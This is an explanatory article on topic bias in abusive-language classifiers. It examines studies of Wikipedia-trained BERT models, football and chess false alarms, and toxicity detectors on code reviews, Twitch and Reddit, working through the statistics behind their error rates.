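An insult is much stronger evidence of abuse than a topic is. One of the 20 topics in the Wikipedia corpus consists almost entirely of swearing and insults, and 97% of its comments are Toxic. The odds formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 300 for this topic, compared with 2 for general topics. When a post contains that kind of language, its subject makes little difference to the result.

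Training widens this gap. In a logistic regression, each training example changes the weights of the words it contains in proportion to the difference between its label and its current score. If an insult has already brought an abusive post's score to 0.97, the remaining error is 0.03 and the weights of the other words hardly change. If an abusive post contains no insult and has a score of 0.10, the error is 0.90, and the weights of its words increase 30 times as much. In a sexist tweet without insults, those words may be "football" and "commentator".

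A neural network could learn to recognise the stereotype instead, but that is harder. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which an easy feature and a hard one each helped predict a label. When both were highly predictive, classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. The features were artificial, but spotting the word "football" is surely easier than spotting contempt in a politely worded sentence.

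Some errors on implicit hate speech fit this account. In tests in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful. It tended to label tweets about the American alt-right as harmless, even when they were hateful. It made both kinds of error with tweets about Islam. The pattern does not prove topic bias, because posts on some of these subjects may be harder to judge.

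Implicit abuse leads to false alarms only if a post's subject helps predict its label in the corpus. Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT on three Twitter corpora and found that it tended to classify posts without slurs or swear words as benign, even when they were abusive. In one of these, the Founta corpus, 2,292 of the 4,965 hateful tweets contain no such words. Boosted random sampling gave that corpus benign tweets on many subjects, so the subject is probably a weak clue, and the classifier misses much of the implicit abuse. In the Waseem corpus the subject is a strong clue, so a classifier can detect more of the implicit abuse, but it also flags harmless tweets on the same subjects.

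### When a subject is legitimate evidence

Some subjects do attract more abuse than others. In *Topic-driven toxicity*, Salminen, Sengün and colleagues (2020) scored 320,246 comments on Al Jazeera news videos. Comments on videos about racism, war or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict were more toxic on average than those on videos about science or the arts. However, the scores came from an automatic service trained on social media comments, so topic bias in that service could account for part of the difference. Videos on usually calm topics also drew toxic comments when politics or religion came up.

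If posts about a subject are abusive as often in the corpus as on the platform, using the subject as evidence reduces the classifier's average error. The subject should still count for little. If 1% of all posts are abusive and a subject triples the odds, about 97% of the posts about it are still harmless.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to decide which words a classifier should use. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that a text's correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that label to the first one.

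For "football", both are low. A sexist tweet about a football commentator would still be sexist if the sport were tennis, and adding the word "football" to a harmless post does not make it abusive. The word predicts abuse in the Waseem corpus only because of how the tweets were collected. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from film reviews, where a famous title can predict praise because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films.

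The word "woman" can be necessary to a post's abuse, but it is far from sufficient. A tweet whose author claims never to have had an intelligent conversation with a woman is no longer sexist if "a parrot" replaces "a woman", yet most posts that mention women are harmless. A classifier therefore has to use the word together with what the post says about women, and removing every subject word from its input would take away evidence it needs.

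Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that correlation alone cannot separate these cases, because almost every word correlates with a label to some degree. In his example, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, so both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review. Other reviewers may prefer sushi, but "delicious" will still be praise. How often people mention a subject favourably varies between sources much more than the meanings of words do. By the same reasoning, an insult should keep most of its value as evidence of abuse on a new platform, although some communities use slurs among themselves without hostility. How well "football" predicts abuse depends on who was arguing about it when the researchers collected their data.

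This can be checked for the Wikipedia corpus using the topic shares that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko published. They also applied their topic model to the Founta corpus and found general topics in 58% of the Abusive tweets and 51% of the Normal ones. The likelihood ratio for general topics is 2.0 on Wikipedia but only 1.1 on Twitter, where such topics are almost useless for identifying abuse. Platform-specific topics remain more informative, with a ratio of 0.38 on Twitter against 0.31 on Wikipedia, but only 21% of Normal tweets fall under them. These figures are rough, because a topic model fitted to Wikipedia comments may sort tweets badly. But the classifier's errors follow the same pattern. After training on the full Wikipedia corpus, it wrongly flagged 5% of Normal tweets on general topics and 1% of those on platform-specific ones.

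## The experiment that varied the topics of Wikipedia training comments

Few studies vary only the topics in an abuse classifier's training data. In 2022 Yin and Zubiaga noted that research on what affects generalisation had mostly compared entire datasets, which differ in platform, period, labelling rules and class sizes as well as topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko instead trained the same model on different parts of one dataset, the toxicity release of the Wikipedia corpus, and tested the resulting classifiers on tweets.

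### Finding topics with LDA

Nobody had labelled the Wikipedia comments by subject, so Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). This method treats a text as if its writer had produced each word in two random draws. One draw picks a topic from the text's own mix of topics, and the other picks a word from that topic's list of word probabilities. If θₖ is the share of topic k in the text and φₖ(w) is the probability of word w in that topic, then with K topics

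P(w) = θ₁φ₁(w) + θ₂φ₂(w) + … + θ_K φ_K(w)

In the Wikipedia model, "delete" has a probability of 0.102 in a topic about removing articles and images, and "stupid" has a probability of 0.051 in a topic of swearing and insults. If a comment is 70% the deletion topic and 30% the insult topic, and "delete" and "stupid" each have a negligible probability in the other topic, then each word of the comment has about a 7% chance of being "delete" and a 1.5% chance of being "stupid".

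The program has only the words, so it infers the topics and mixes that would best explain them. Words that often occur in the same texts get high probabilities in the same topic. The method does not use the Toxic and Normal labels, so researchers can run it before paying anyone to label the data.

The researcher has to choose the number of topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tried numbers from 10 to 30 and compared their coherence, which measures how closely a topic's most probable words are related in meaning:

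coherence = the average of sim(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of top words

A common choice for sim is how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. A topic with the top words "delete", "image" and "copyright" would have high coherence, while one with "delete", "football" and "Jesus" would have low coherence. Average coherence was highest with 20 topics.

A topic model with a good average score can still contain poor topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko describe the two general topics as incoherent or mixed. Those two topics cover 26% of the Wikipedia comments and at least half the tweets in four of the five test classes, so "general" partly means that the model identified no clear subject.

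### Sorting the topics by hand

The three groups into which they sorted the topics are general (26% of comments), associated with abuse or identity (20%) and platform-specific (54%). These are nine of the 20 topics:

| Group | Typical words | Comments | Labelled Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | know, like, thank, think | 31,210 | 18% |
| General | time, people, life, idiot | 9,598 | 19% |
| Abuse or identity | swear words and insults | 1,294 | 97% |
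| Abuse or identity | kill, die, Jewish, Islam | 997 | 34% |
| Abuse or identity | person, editor, admin, attack | 13,949 | 13% |
| Abuse or identity | English, language, country, nation | 7,706 | 6% |
| Platform-specific | article, section, discuss, editor | 30,128 | 2% |
| Platform-specific | page, Wikipedia, edit, talk | 10,097 | 4% |
| Platform-specific | edit, block, vandal, user | 6,559 | 9% |

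Another reader could reasonably have sorted some of the topics differently. The topic about languages and nations is in the abuse or identity group, although its comments are less often Toxic than those in the platform-specific topic about blocking vandals. The topic about editors and admins covers quarrels between Wikipedia's administrators and its contributors, so it would fit either group, and it makes up 44% of its current group. Without the swearing topic, about 13% of the comments in the abuse or identity group are Toxic, which is less than in the general group.

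Some topics also combine unrelated subjects, such as one with "football", "award" and "gay" among its top words. The platform-specific group includes a topic about universities, law and science, even though people discuss these on any website. Such imprecise groups are more likely to hide a difference between kinds of training data than to create one, but they make it hard to tell exactly which subjects cause an effect.

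### The classifier and the test tweets

The classifier was BERT with one added layer that uses BERT's representation of a comment to label it Toxic or Normal. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fine-tuned it in two passes through the training data. For the main result, they trained it on the whole Wikipedia corpus, since all the test posts came from elsewhere.

The test set's 37,521 abusive tweets came from the Abusive and Hateful classes of the Founta corpus and the Sexist and Racist classes of the Waseem corpus. Its 53,851 benign tweets all came from Founta's Normal class, so the test measures false alarms on fairly ordinary tweets. It leaves out the harmless tweets that Waseem and Hovy found with their search terms, where a classifier might have more trouble telling a contentious subject from abuse.

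Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also used the Wikipedia topic model to assign each tweet to its most probable topic. Each tweet had to be assigned to one of the model's 20 topics even if none fitted, and tweets contain few words to base the assignment on. The model put 21% of the Normal tweets in platform-specific topics, but few of these tweets can have been about editing Wikipedia. Some probably contained links or mentioned television, because "http" and "episode" are typical words of two of the platform-specific topics.

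Bose, Illina and Fohr (2021) met the same difficulty in *Generalisability of Topic Models in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection*, when they applied a topic model trained on the Waseem corpus to the Davidson corpus. The model gave a tweet that insulted someone's girlfriend high weights for topics they had named "sexism in sports" and "cooking show". The tweet mentioned neither, but these were the nearest topics available.

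### Results with the full corpus

The table gives the percentage of tweets in each class that the classifier got right after training on the full Wikipedia corpus. For the abusive classes this is the true positive rate, and for Normal it is the true negative rate.

| Test class | Tweets | All topics | General | Abuse or identity | Platform-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta Abusive | 27,150 | 94% | 94% | 96% | 91% |
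| Founta Hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 65% | 62% | 43% |
| Waseem Sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| Waseem Racist | 1,976 | 35% | 37% | 36% | 20% |
| Founta Normal | 53,851 | 96% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

Differing definitions probably explain much of the difference between the abusive classes. Founta's Abusive class, like Toxic, covers rude and hurtful language in general. The other three cover attacks on particular groups, which can be polite in tone. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko add that the Wikipedia corpus has few examples of such attacks and covers the targeted groups very unevenly. One account also wrote nearly all of the racist tweets, so the figure for that class mostly reflects that account's tweets.

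The differences between topic groups look more like topic bias. In every abusive class, the classifier missed the most abuse in tweets on platform-specific topics. It was also most accurate on Normal tweets about those topics. A classifier that treated Wikipedia's vocabulary as a sign that a tweet is harmless would produce both results.

But the groups also differ in how explicit the abuse is. The topic model assigned 12% of the Abusive tweets and 8% of the Hateful ones to the swearing topic, and the classifier caught nearly all of these, which raises the average for the abuse or identity group. Without them, the classifier's accuracy on Hateful tweets in that group would be about 52%, much closer to the 43% for platform-specific topics. The classifier also flagged 74% of the Normal tweets in the swearing topic, though there were only about 50 of them.

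All these percentages depend on the Founta labels being correct, and some may not be. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) used a topic model of that corpus and an estimate of the probability that each tweet was in African-American English. Two topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive, and one of them was strongly associated with that dialect. If the labellers mistook some harmless tweets in the dialect for abuse, the classifier was scored as correct when it made the same mistake.

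### Changing the class ratio and the size

Removing comments on some topics from a corpus also changes its size and its ratio of Toxic to Normal comments. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko therefore tested the effects of ratio and size separately.

To test the effect of the ratio of Normal to Toxic comments, the researchers kept all the Toxic comments and added varying numbers of randomly chosen Normal ones. As the number of Normal comments grew, the classifier caught less abuse in all four abusive classes and wrongly flagged fewer Normal tweets. The drop in detected abuse was small for Founta's Abusive class and large for the other three. This would be expected if insults are strong enough evidence for the classifier to flag a tweet even when abuse is rarer in the training data, but subtler signs of abuse are not.

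An earlier paper, *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), concluded from cross-dataset tests that adding non-abusive posts may make a classifier generalise worse. The ratio experiment suggests that adding them reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so whether the classifier is worse overall depends on how much each error matters.

The experiment tested the effect of training set size by comparing balanced sets of 10,000 and 30,000 comments, with five random samples of each. Average accuracy did not change. BERT has already learned a great deal of English before fine-tuning, so 10,000 comments may be enough for it to learn what this corpus can teach about abuse. However, Yin and Zubiaga list small datasets among the obstacles to generalisation, and two sizes, both balanced, are too few to show that size never matters.

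### Training on one group of topics at a time

In the central experiment, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained each classifier on one of the three topic groups. Each training set had 3,000 Toxic comments and either 3,000 or 27,000 Normal ones. They repeated each combination five times and averaged the results. The sets for all three groups had the same size and class ratio, so neither could explain a difference between the groups.

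At both ratios, the classifier trained on platform-specific comments caught more abuse than the other two but classified far fewer Normal tweets correctly, a drop that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko call "a big loss". The other two classifiers performed about equally well, though the one trained on the abuse or identity group was slightly better at recognising Hateful tweets, especially with balanced classes, probably because its training comments contained more hostility towards identity groups.

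The five runs are not fully independent. The published topic counts imply that the platform-specific group contains only about 2,800 Toxic comments and the abuse or identity group slightly fewer than 27,000 Normal ones, so the stated set sizes must be rounded or some comments must appear twice. In both cases, repeated runs on those sets used nearly the same comments, so they show little about how the results would vary with a new sample from Wikipedia.

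Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute the false alarms to the narrowness of the Normal class. Nearly all its comments were about Wikipedia, so the classifier learned to label anything unlike them as Toxic. This is plausible, but it assumes that the Toxic comments in the training set contained less Wikipedia vocabulary than the Normal ones. Both classes were mainly about Wikipedia, so without that difference a lack of Wikipedia vocabulary would not point to toxicity. The Toxic comments may well have contained less of it, since LDA describes each comment as a mixture of topics and an editor's complaint about a deleted page can turn into a string of everyday insults. Comparing the topic mixtures of the two classes would have shown whether they did.

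The experiment also changed the Toxic and Normal comments together. Keeping the same 3,000 Toxic comments in every training set and changing only the topics of the Normal ones would have shown more directly that the Normal class was responsible.

A classifier that catches more abuse and flags more harmless posts behaves like one with a lower threshold. If training on platform-specific comments only raised every tweet's score by a similar amount, a higher threshold would correct most of the damage, but no threshold would do so if the training made harmless and abusive tweets harder to tell apart. Accuracy at a single threshold cannot distinguish these cases. In practice, the false alarms would remain in both, because a moderator with no labelled posts from the new platform does not know where to move the threshold.

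The large effect appeared only in these restricted training sets. The full corpus has about 60,000 Normal comments outside the platform-specific group, and the classifier trained on it got 96% of Normal tweets right. Removing the platform-specific comments from the full corpus raised that figure by only one percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow benign class can cause many false alarms, but much weaker evidence that the Wikipedia corpus as released has a serious problem with them. Because the experiment used only one source corpus, it cannot show how common the problem is in others.

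### How one score hid the trade-off

The F1 scores in the ratio experiment were nearly equal, at 0.899 for the full corpus and 0.896 for equal classes. Each score is an average of the F1 for the abusive and benign classes, weighted by class size.

The formula shows why they hardly differ. Let TP be the number of abusive posts flagged and TN the number of benign posts passed, and let FP and FN be the false positives and false negatives. The harmonic mean of precision and recall then becomes

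F1 (abusive) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 (benign) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Both denominators contain the sum of missed insults and false alarms, so a classifier can miss a few thousand fewer insults and raise a few thousand more false alarms with little effect on either score.

The test set's class sizes make this concrete. The per-class results for the full corpus imply that the classifier caught about 80% of all the abusive tweets and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones. Compare it with an imaginary classifier that catches 86% and wrongly flags 8%:

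| | Full-corpus classifier | Imaginary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets missed | 7,338 | 5,253 |
| Benign tweets flagged | 2,154 | 4,308 |
| Total errors | 9,492 | 9,561 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Precision if 1% of posts are abusive | 17% | 10% |

The first score is 0.895 instead of the published 0.899 because the calculation starts from rounded percentages. The hypothetical classifier wrongly flags twice as many harmless tweets as the full-corpus classifier but has the same F1, because 41% of the test tweets are abusive and the extra abuse it catches offsets the extra errors. On a platform where 1% of posts are abusive, for every 10,000 posts it would catch about six more abusive ones than the full-corpus classifier and wrongly flag about 400 more harmless ones.

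The average also hides differences among the abusive classes. The classifier scores 94% on Founta's Abusive tweets and 26% on sexist tweets, but the Abusive tweets count for more in the average because they make up 72% of the abusive part of the test set.

In a more extreme case, Bose and colleagues trained two classifiers on HatEval, a corpus of tweets labelled for hatred of women and immigrants, and tested them on the Davidson corpus. One was HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on abusive Reddit comments. The other used only each tweet's mixture of 15 topics. The topic-only classifier had the higher macro-averaged F1, 64.4 against 59.2, but the published counts imply that it wrongly flagged 66% of the benign tweets, compared with 3% for HateBERT. It scored higher because it caught 92% of the abusive tweets, compared with 51% for HateBERT, and most of the Davidson test set is abusive.

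Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko recommend reporting the accuracy for each class separately and weighing errors by the harm they do. Anyone who knows the class sizes can calculate F1 from the per-class figures, but cannot recover those figures from F1 alone. Moderators can also use the per-class figures to estimate precision on a platform where abuse is more or less common.

### Later work

The follow-up studies test related questions rather than repeat the experiment on another corpus. In the closest one, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained classifiers on the Founta corpus and on the Wikipedia corpus without many of its platform-specific Normal comments. They then tested the classifiers on two collections of tweets about COVID-19 and Asian people. They counted 85% of the abuse in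 one collection as explicit, compared with 8% in the other.

They also trained a classifier whose only Toxic examples came from the swearing topic. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random abusive post above a random benign one. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Mostly explicit abuse | Mostly implicit abuse |
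|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia, Toxic examples from the swearing topic only | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Classifiers trained on Toxic examples from a single topic did almost as well on mostly explicit abuse as those trained on the full range of topics, but they did little better than guessing on mostly implicit abuse. The variety of topics in the Toxic class therefore seems to matter mainly for detecting implicit abuse, which the 2020 experiment did not examine separately.

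The same study tested whether the classifiers treated the pandemic as a sign of abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged the internal representations of harmless tweets about COVID-19 to get a direction representing the subject. They then moved the representations of 2,000 random tweets slightly in that direction and counted how often the abuse score rose. It practically never did, even for a classifier trained on a corpus of prejudice against East Asians. Wich and colleagues had found "virus" and "wuhan" to be typical of the hostile class in that corpus, but it also has many harmless tweets about the pandemic, which may have kept the classifier from associating the subject with abuse. However, the direction was built from tweets containing "covid" or "pandemic", so the test could have missed a reliance on "wuhan".

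In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues addressed the threshold problem. They studied strongly negative descriptions of protected groups, which are common in abuse but also occur in posts that condemn it. Their test set had 140 hateful sentences with such descriptions and 140 sentences objecting to them. They measured accuracy at every possible threshold and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that reacted only to the negative words would score 0.50, because it would be right on half the sentences at any threshold.

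Of three publicly available classifiers, one trained on a collection called TweetEval scored 0.50, and no change to its threshold would have made it useful on these sentences. The other two, trained on Jigsaw and Civil Comments data, scored 0.40 and 0.41. Negative emotion is not a topic, but researchers could build the same kind of test for a topic, using abusive and harmless posts about the same subject.

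In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separate causes of a classifier's loss of performance. They trained on one English corpus and tested on another corpus in English, French and Arabic. They attributed the drop on the English part to the change of dataset, and any further drop on the other languages to the change of language. The dataset effect was much larger.

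Ren and colleagues (2026) describe the separation of causes in Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's 2020 study as only "conceptual". This is partly fair, because the 2020 study never estimated how much of the loss came from topics and how much from definitions. But it did vary the topics experimentally, whereas Ren and colleagues did not vary them and reported a dataset effect that combines topics, definitions and class proportions in a single number.

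## False alarms on football and chess

A direct way to look for topic bias is to run a trained classifier on harmless posts about one subject and count how many it flags. Wiegand and colleagues did this with tweets about sport, and Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, with YouTube comments about chess. More than 80% of the flags were wrong in both tests. But the classifier in the football test flagged about seven in ten of the harmless tweets, while the two in the chess test each flagged at most about one in a hundred of the harmless comments.

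### Choosing the words to test

Wiegand and colleagues chose "football" and "sport" because both words were near the top of their list of words typical of abusive tweets in the Waseem corpus. They ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, abusive) = log₂ [ P(w, abusive) / (P(w) × P(abusive)) ]

P(w) is the share of posts that contain the word w, P(abusive) is the share that are abusive, and P(w, abusive) is the share that are both. If a word had no connection with abuse, P(w, abusive) would equal P(w) × P(abusive) and the PMI would be 0. Dividing the top and bottom by P(w) gives a form that is easier to read:

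PMI(w, abusive) = log₂ [ P(abusive | w) / P(abusive) ]

So PMI compares the rate of abuse among posts containing the word with the rate in the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 posts, of which 3,500 are abusive:

| Word | Posts containing it | Of these, abusive | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "football" | 100 | 95 (95%) | 1.44 |
| A mild insult | 400 | 300 (75%) | 1.10 |
| "today" | 200 | 70 (35%) | 0 |

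"Football" ranks above the insult, although the insult occurs in three times as many abusive posts, because PMI does not measure how common a word is. A word that occurred only once, in an abusive post, would get the highest possible score, 1.51, so a list like this needs a minimum count to exclude rare words.

The highest possible score also depends on how much of the corpus is abusive. It is about 2.8 for the Founta corpus and 1.5 for the Waseem corpus, so comparing the words on the two lists is safer than comparing their scores. The top ten words for Founta are all abusive, while the Waseem list begins with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer" and has "sport" in eighth place. Wiegand and colleagues compared two Twitter corpora so that a difference between platforms could not explain the contrast.

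Words for groups of people can be as skewed as words for sports. In the Warner corpus, 14.3% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. Counting each mention as a separate post gives a PMI of about 2.5.

### The football test

Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on the Waseem corpus and ran it on a random sample of 500 other tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive.

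These figures imply a false positive rate of at least 68%. If 25 tweets were abusive and the classifier flagged them all, it also flagged 325 of the 475 harmless tweets. If it missed some of the abuse, or if fewer than 25 tweets were abusive, the rate was higher. Precision was at most 25 in 350, or 7%.

This classifier would likely flag about two of every three harmless tweets containing those words. By comparison, the BERT classifier that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on the full Wikipedia corpus wrongly flagged 4% of the tweets labelled Normal in the Founta corpus.

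Most subjects would presumably cause fewer false alarms than football, though, because Wiegand and colleagues chose two of the words most skewed towards abuse, in the corpus where they found the effect most pronounced. They say the Warner and Kumar corpora would give similar results but do not publish figures for them.

The study also had no control group. Running the classifier on 500 tweets about gardening could have shown how many flags came from the sports words and how many from a general tendency to flag tweets unlike the harmless ones in the corpus.

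In their word-removal test, deleting 25 topic words, including "football" and "sport", lowered the in-domain F1 by almost six points, and precision and recall fell about equally. This suggests that the words helped the classifier avoid both false alarms and missed abuse within the corpus, although they probably caused most of its errors on ordinary football tweets.

The drop may understate how much the classifier relied on subject matter, because other topic words stayed in the corpus. Wiegand and colleagues picked the 25 deleted words from the top 100 on their list, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They did not report how many of the 500 football tweets the retrained classifier flagged, which would have been the most direct check. A large fall in that number would have shown that the deleted words had caused many of the flags.

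### The YouTube suspension and the chess study

On 28 June 2020, YouTube cut off Antonio Radić, the host of a popular chess channel, while he was streaming an interview with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The notice cited "harmful and dangerous" content. YouTube reversed the decision within 24 hours. Radić guessed that talk of black against white had caused the cutoff.

YouTube said only that the removal was a mistake, according to Wired's *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (2021). The notice did not mention hate, and the removal may have been made by a hate speech classifier, another kind of filter or a person.

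Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh asked whether such a mistake was plausible. They collected 681,995 comments by 172,034 users on 8,818 videos from five chess channels. More than 60% of the comments came from Radić's channel. They ran two classifiers on all the comments. One was an existing classifier trained on the Davidson corpus of tweets, and the other was BERT, trained on labelled posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They then read 100 randomly chosen flagged comments for each classifier.

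| | Twitter classifier | Stormfront classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Approximate number flagged | 8,500 | 2,900 |
| Harmless, of 100 flags checked | 87 | 82 |
| Hateful, of 100 flags checked | 5 | 15 |
| Unclear, of 100 flags checked | 8 | 3 |
| Approximate false positive rate | 1.1% | 0.35% |

The last row is not in their paper, which calls the 87% and 82% "false positive rates", although they are the shares of flags that were wrong. Multiplying these by the share of all comments flagged gives a estimate of the share of harmless comments that the classifier flagged, about 1.1% (1.25% × 0.87) and 0.35% (0.43% × 0.82). Strictly, these results should be divided by the share of comments that are harmless, which nobody measured. But even if 5% of the comments were hateful, the estimates would rise only to 1.14% and 0.37%.

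In a separate sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, 82.4% were harmless, 11.9% were hateful and 5.7% were unclear.

### Why most flags were wrong although most comments passed

Out of every 10,000 of these chess comments, the Twitter classifier flags 125, of which about 109 are harmless, six are hateful and ten are unclear. A harmless comment has only about a one in 90 chance of being flagged, but a moderator who reads the flagged comments will find few worth removing.

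Precision is low mainly because hateful comments about chess are rare. On a forum where 10% of comments were hateful, a classifier that caught half of them and had the same 1.1% false positive rate would have 83% precision. The finding that 87% of flags on chess comments were wrong is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that chess confuses the classifier.

The false positive rate would be better evidence, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh had no comparison group. The Twitter classifier might also have flagged 1.1% of harmless comments on cooking videos, in which case the topic of chess would have made no difference to the rate. The football result depends less on a comparison, because a classifier that flags 68% of any large group of harmless posts is failing badly.

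The two rates also measure slightly different things. Every tweet in the football test contained one of the suspect words, while many chess comments just thank the host or discuss a player. If, say, all the false alarms came from the 5% of chess comments that combined a colour with a violent word, the false positive rate for those comments would be about 22%. The published figures don't separate these comments from the rest.

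The Stormfront classifier made about a third as many false alarms and, judging by the checked samples, caught about as many hateful comments, an estimated 440 against 430. Those estimates are rough because they rest on only 15 and five comments. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that it did better because the Stormfront posts contained hatred of Black people in a wider range of contexts. That is possible, but the classifiers also differ in design, so the training data may not be the cause.

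### Ambiguous words and unfamiliar subjects

The chess comments use words that often occur in racist posts, but with different meanings. "Black" and "white" are the two sides, and a player can attack, threaten or capture the opponent's pieces. One flagged comment begins "White's attack on Black is brutal". Another praises a beautiful attacking sequence, mentions that black was on the back foot, and thanks the host.

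Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh showed how different these senses are by training separate word embeddings on three sets of YouTube comments and using them to complete the analogy "black is to slave as white is to". The embeddings from comments on Fox News and CNN videos gave "slavemaster". Those from the chess comments gave "slave", presumably because the two colours occur in much the same contexts in chess.

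In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI May Mistake Chess Discussions as Racist Talk* (2021), KhudaBukhsh offered a second explanation, which is that training datasets probably contain few examples of chess talk.

An unfamiliar subject is unlikely to cause false alarms on its own. The Davidson corpus consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, so it probably contains little chess talk, and the subject was probably new to the Twitter classifier. If unfamiliarity alone triggered flags, the classifier should have flagged far more than 1.25% of the comments. However, it has a separate class for language that is offensive but not hateful, so some unfamiliar comments may have been placed there and not counted as hate speech.

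Colour words alone do not seem to be enough to cause a false alarm either. Wired ran some of the comments through classifiers from Jigsaw and Facebook. A comment about the white king escaping black's attack was rated 90% likely not to be hate speech. The one about white's brutal attack, which also describes white "stomping" on black's defences, was rated more than 60% likely to be hate speech. Both mention the two colours and an attack, so the more violent wording may explain the different ratings, although two comments are too few to tell.

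Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh could have distinguished between the explanations by changing "black" and "white" to "red" and "blue" in the flagged comments and running the classifiers again. If the flags had disappeared, the colour words would have been necessary to trigger them. Comments about an unfamiliar hobby with no ambiguous vocabulary, such as knitting, would have tested the effect of the subject.

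"Football" is a clearer example of topic bias because the word means the same thing in a sexist tweet and a harmless one. But football fans also use ambiguous words. *Catching Stray Balls* (2025), a study of football discussions on Reddit, notes that fans may call a team "the whites" or "the blacks" after its shirt colour, which can set off false alarms. The study does not measure how often this happens.

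### Software developers

Programmers also use violent words in harmless ways, such as when they kill processes, execute programs and remove dead code. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) labelled 6,533 comments from code reviews, in which programmers check one another's changes. They used these comments to test five classifiers, including Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring toxicity.

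Perspective's precision was 0.40 on the code reviews, compared with 0.76 on a sample of Jigsaw's own test data. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless review comments and 15% of the harmless comments in the Jigsaw sample. Neither rate applies to ordinary code reviews, because Sarker and colleagues filled about half their sample with comments that Perspective had scored as probably toxic. In the full collection of about 1.34 million review comments, Perspective flagged only 3,213, or 0.24%, so its false positive rate there cannot have been much higher. As with chess, most of the few comments it flagged were probably harmless.

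Two of the other classifiers were neural networks trained on the Kaggle version of the Wikipedia corpus. Each wrongly flagged only about 3% of the harmless comments in the sample but missed more than 70% of the toxic ones. An unfamiliar subject can therefore lead a classifier to miss abuse instead of raising false alarms. Differences in labelling may also have contributed to the misses, since Sarker and colleagues counted any swearing as toxic, whatever its target.

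Retraining one of these networks on the code reviews raised its precision from 0.71 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.29 to 0.89. This was an in-domain test, so some of the gain may come from quirks of the sample. It still suggests that ambiguity and unfamiliarity are partly the same problem, in that a classifier is more likely to misread "kill" if its training data contains only one of the word's meanings.

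Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, report a newer test on developers' conversations. The large language model Nemotron-3-Super flagged none of the 696 harmless conversations as toxic, but it missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

### Sensitive words on Twitch and moderators on Reddit

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the tool that filters chat on the streaming site Twitch, by sending messages to private channels. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. At its strictest setting, it caught only 22% of hateful messages, but it blocked all those to which the researchers had added slurs. These results suggest that AutoMod relies on particular words more than on topics, so the 89.5% figure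 does not measure topic bias.

A test on Reddit more closely resembles the football test. For *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each of 60 subreddits, the site's separate forums, to predict which comments moderators would remove. They then had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that contained the word "mod", short for moderator, without criticising anyone. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50 comments.

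The comments were artificial, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural wording may have triggered some flags. In addition, these classifiers predict whether moderators will remove a comment, which can happen for reasons other than abuse. For example, moderators who dislike being discussed may remove a polite comment about themselves, and a classifier that flags it has correctly predicted the removal even though the comment isn't abusive.

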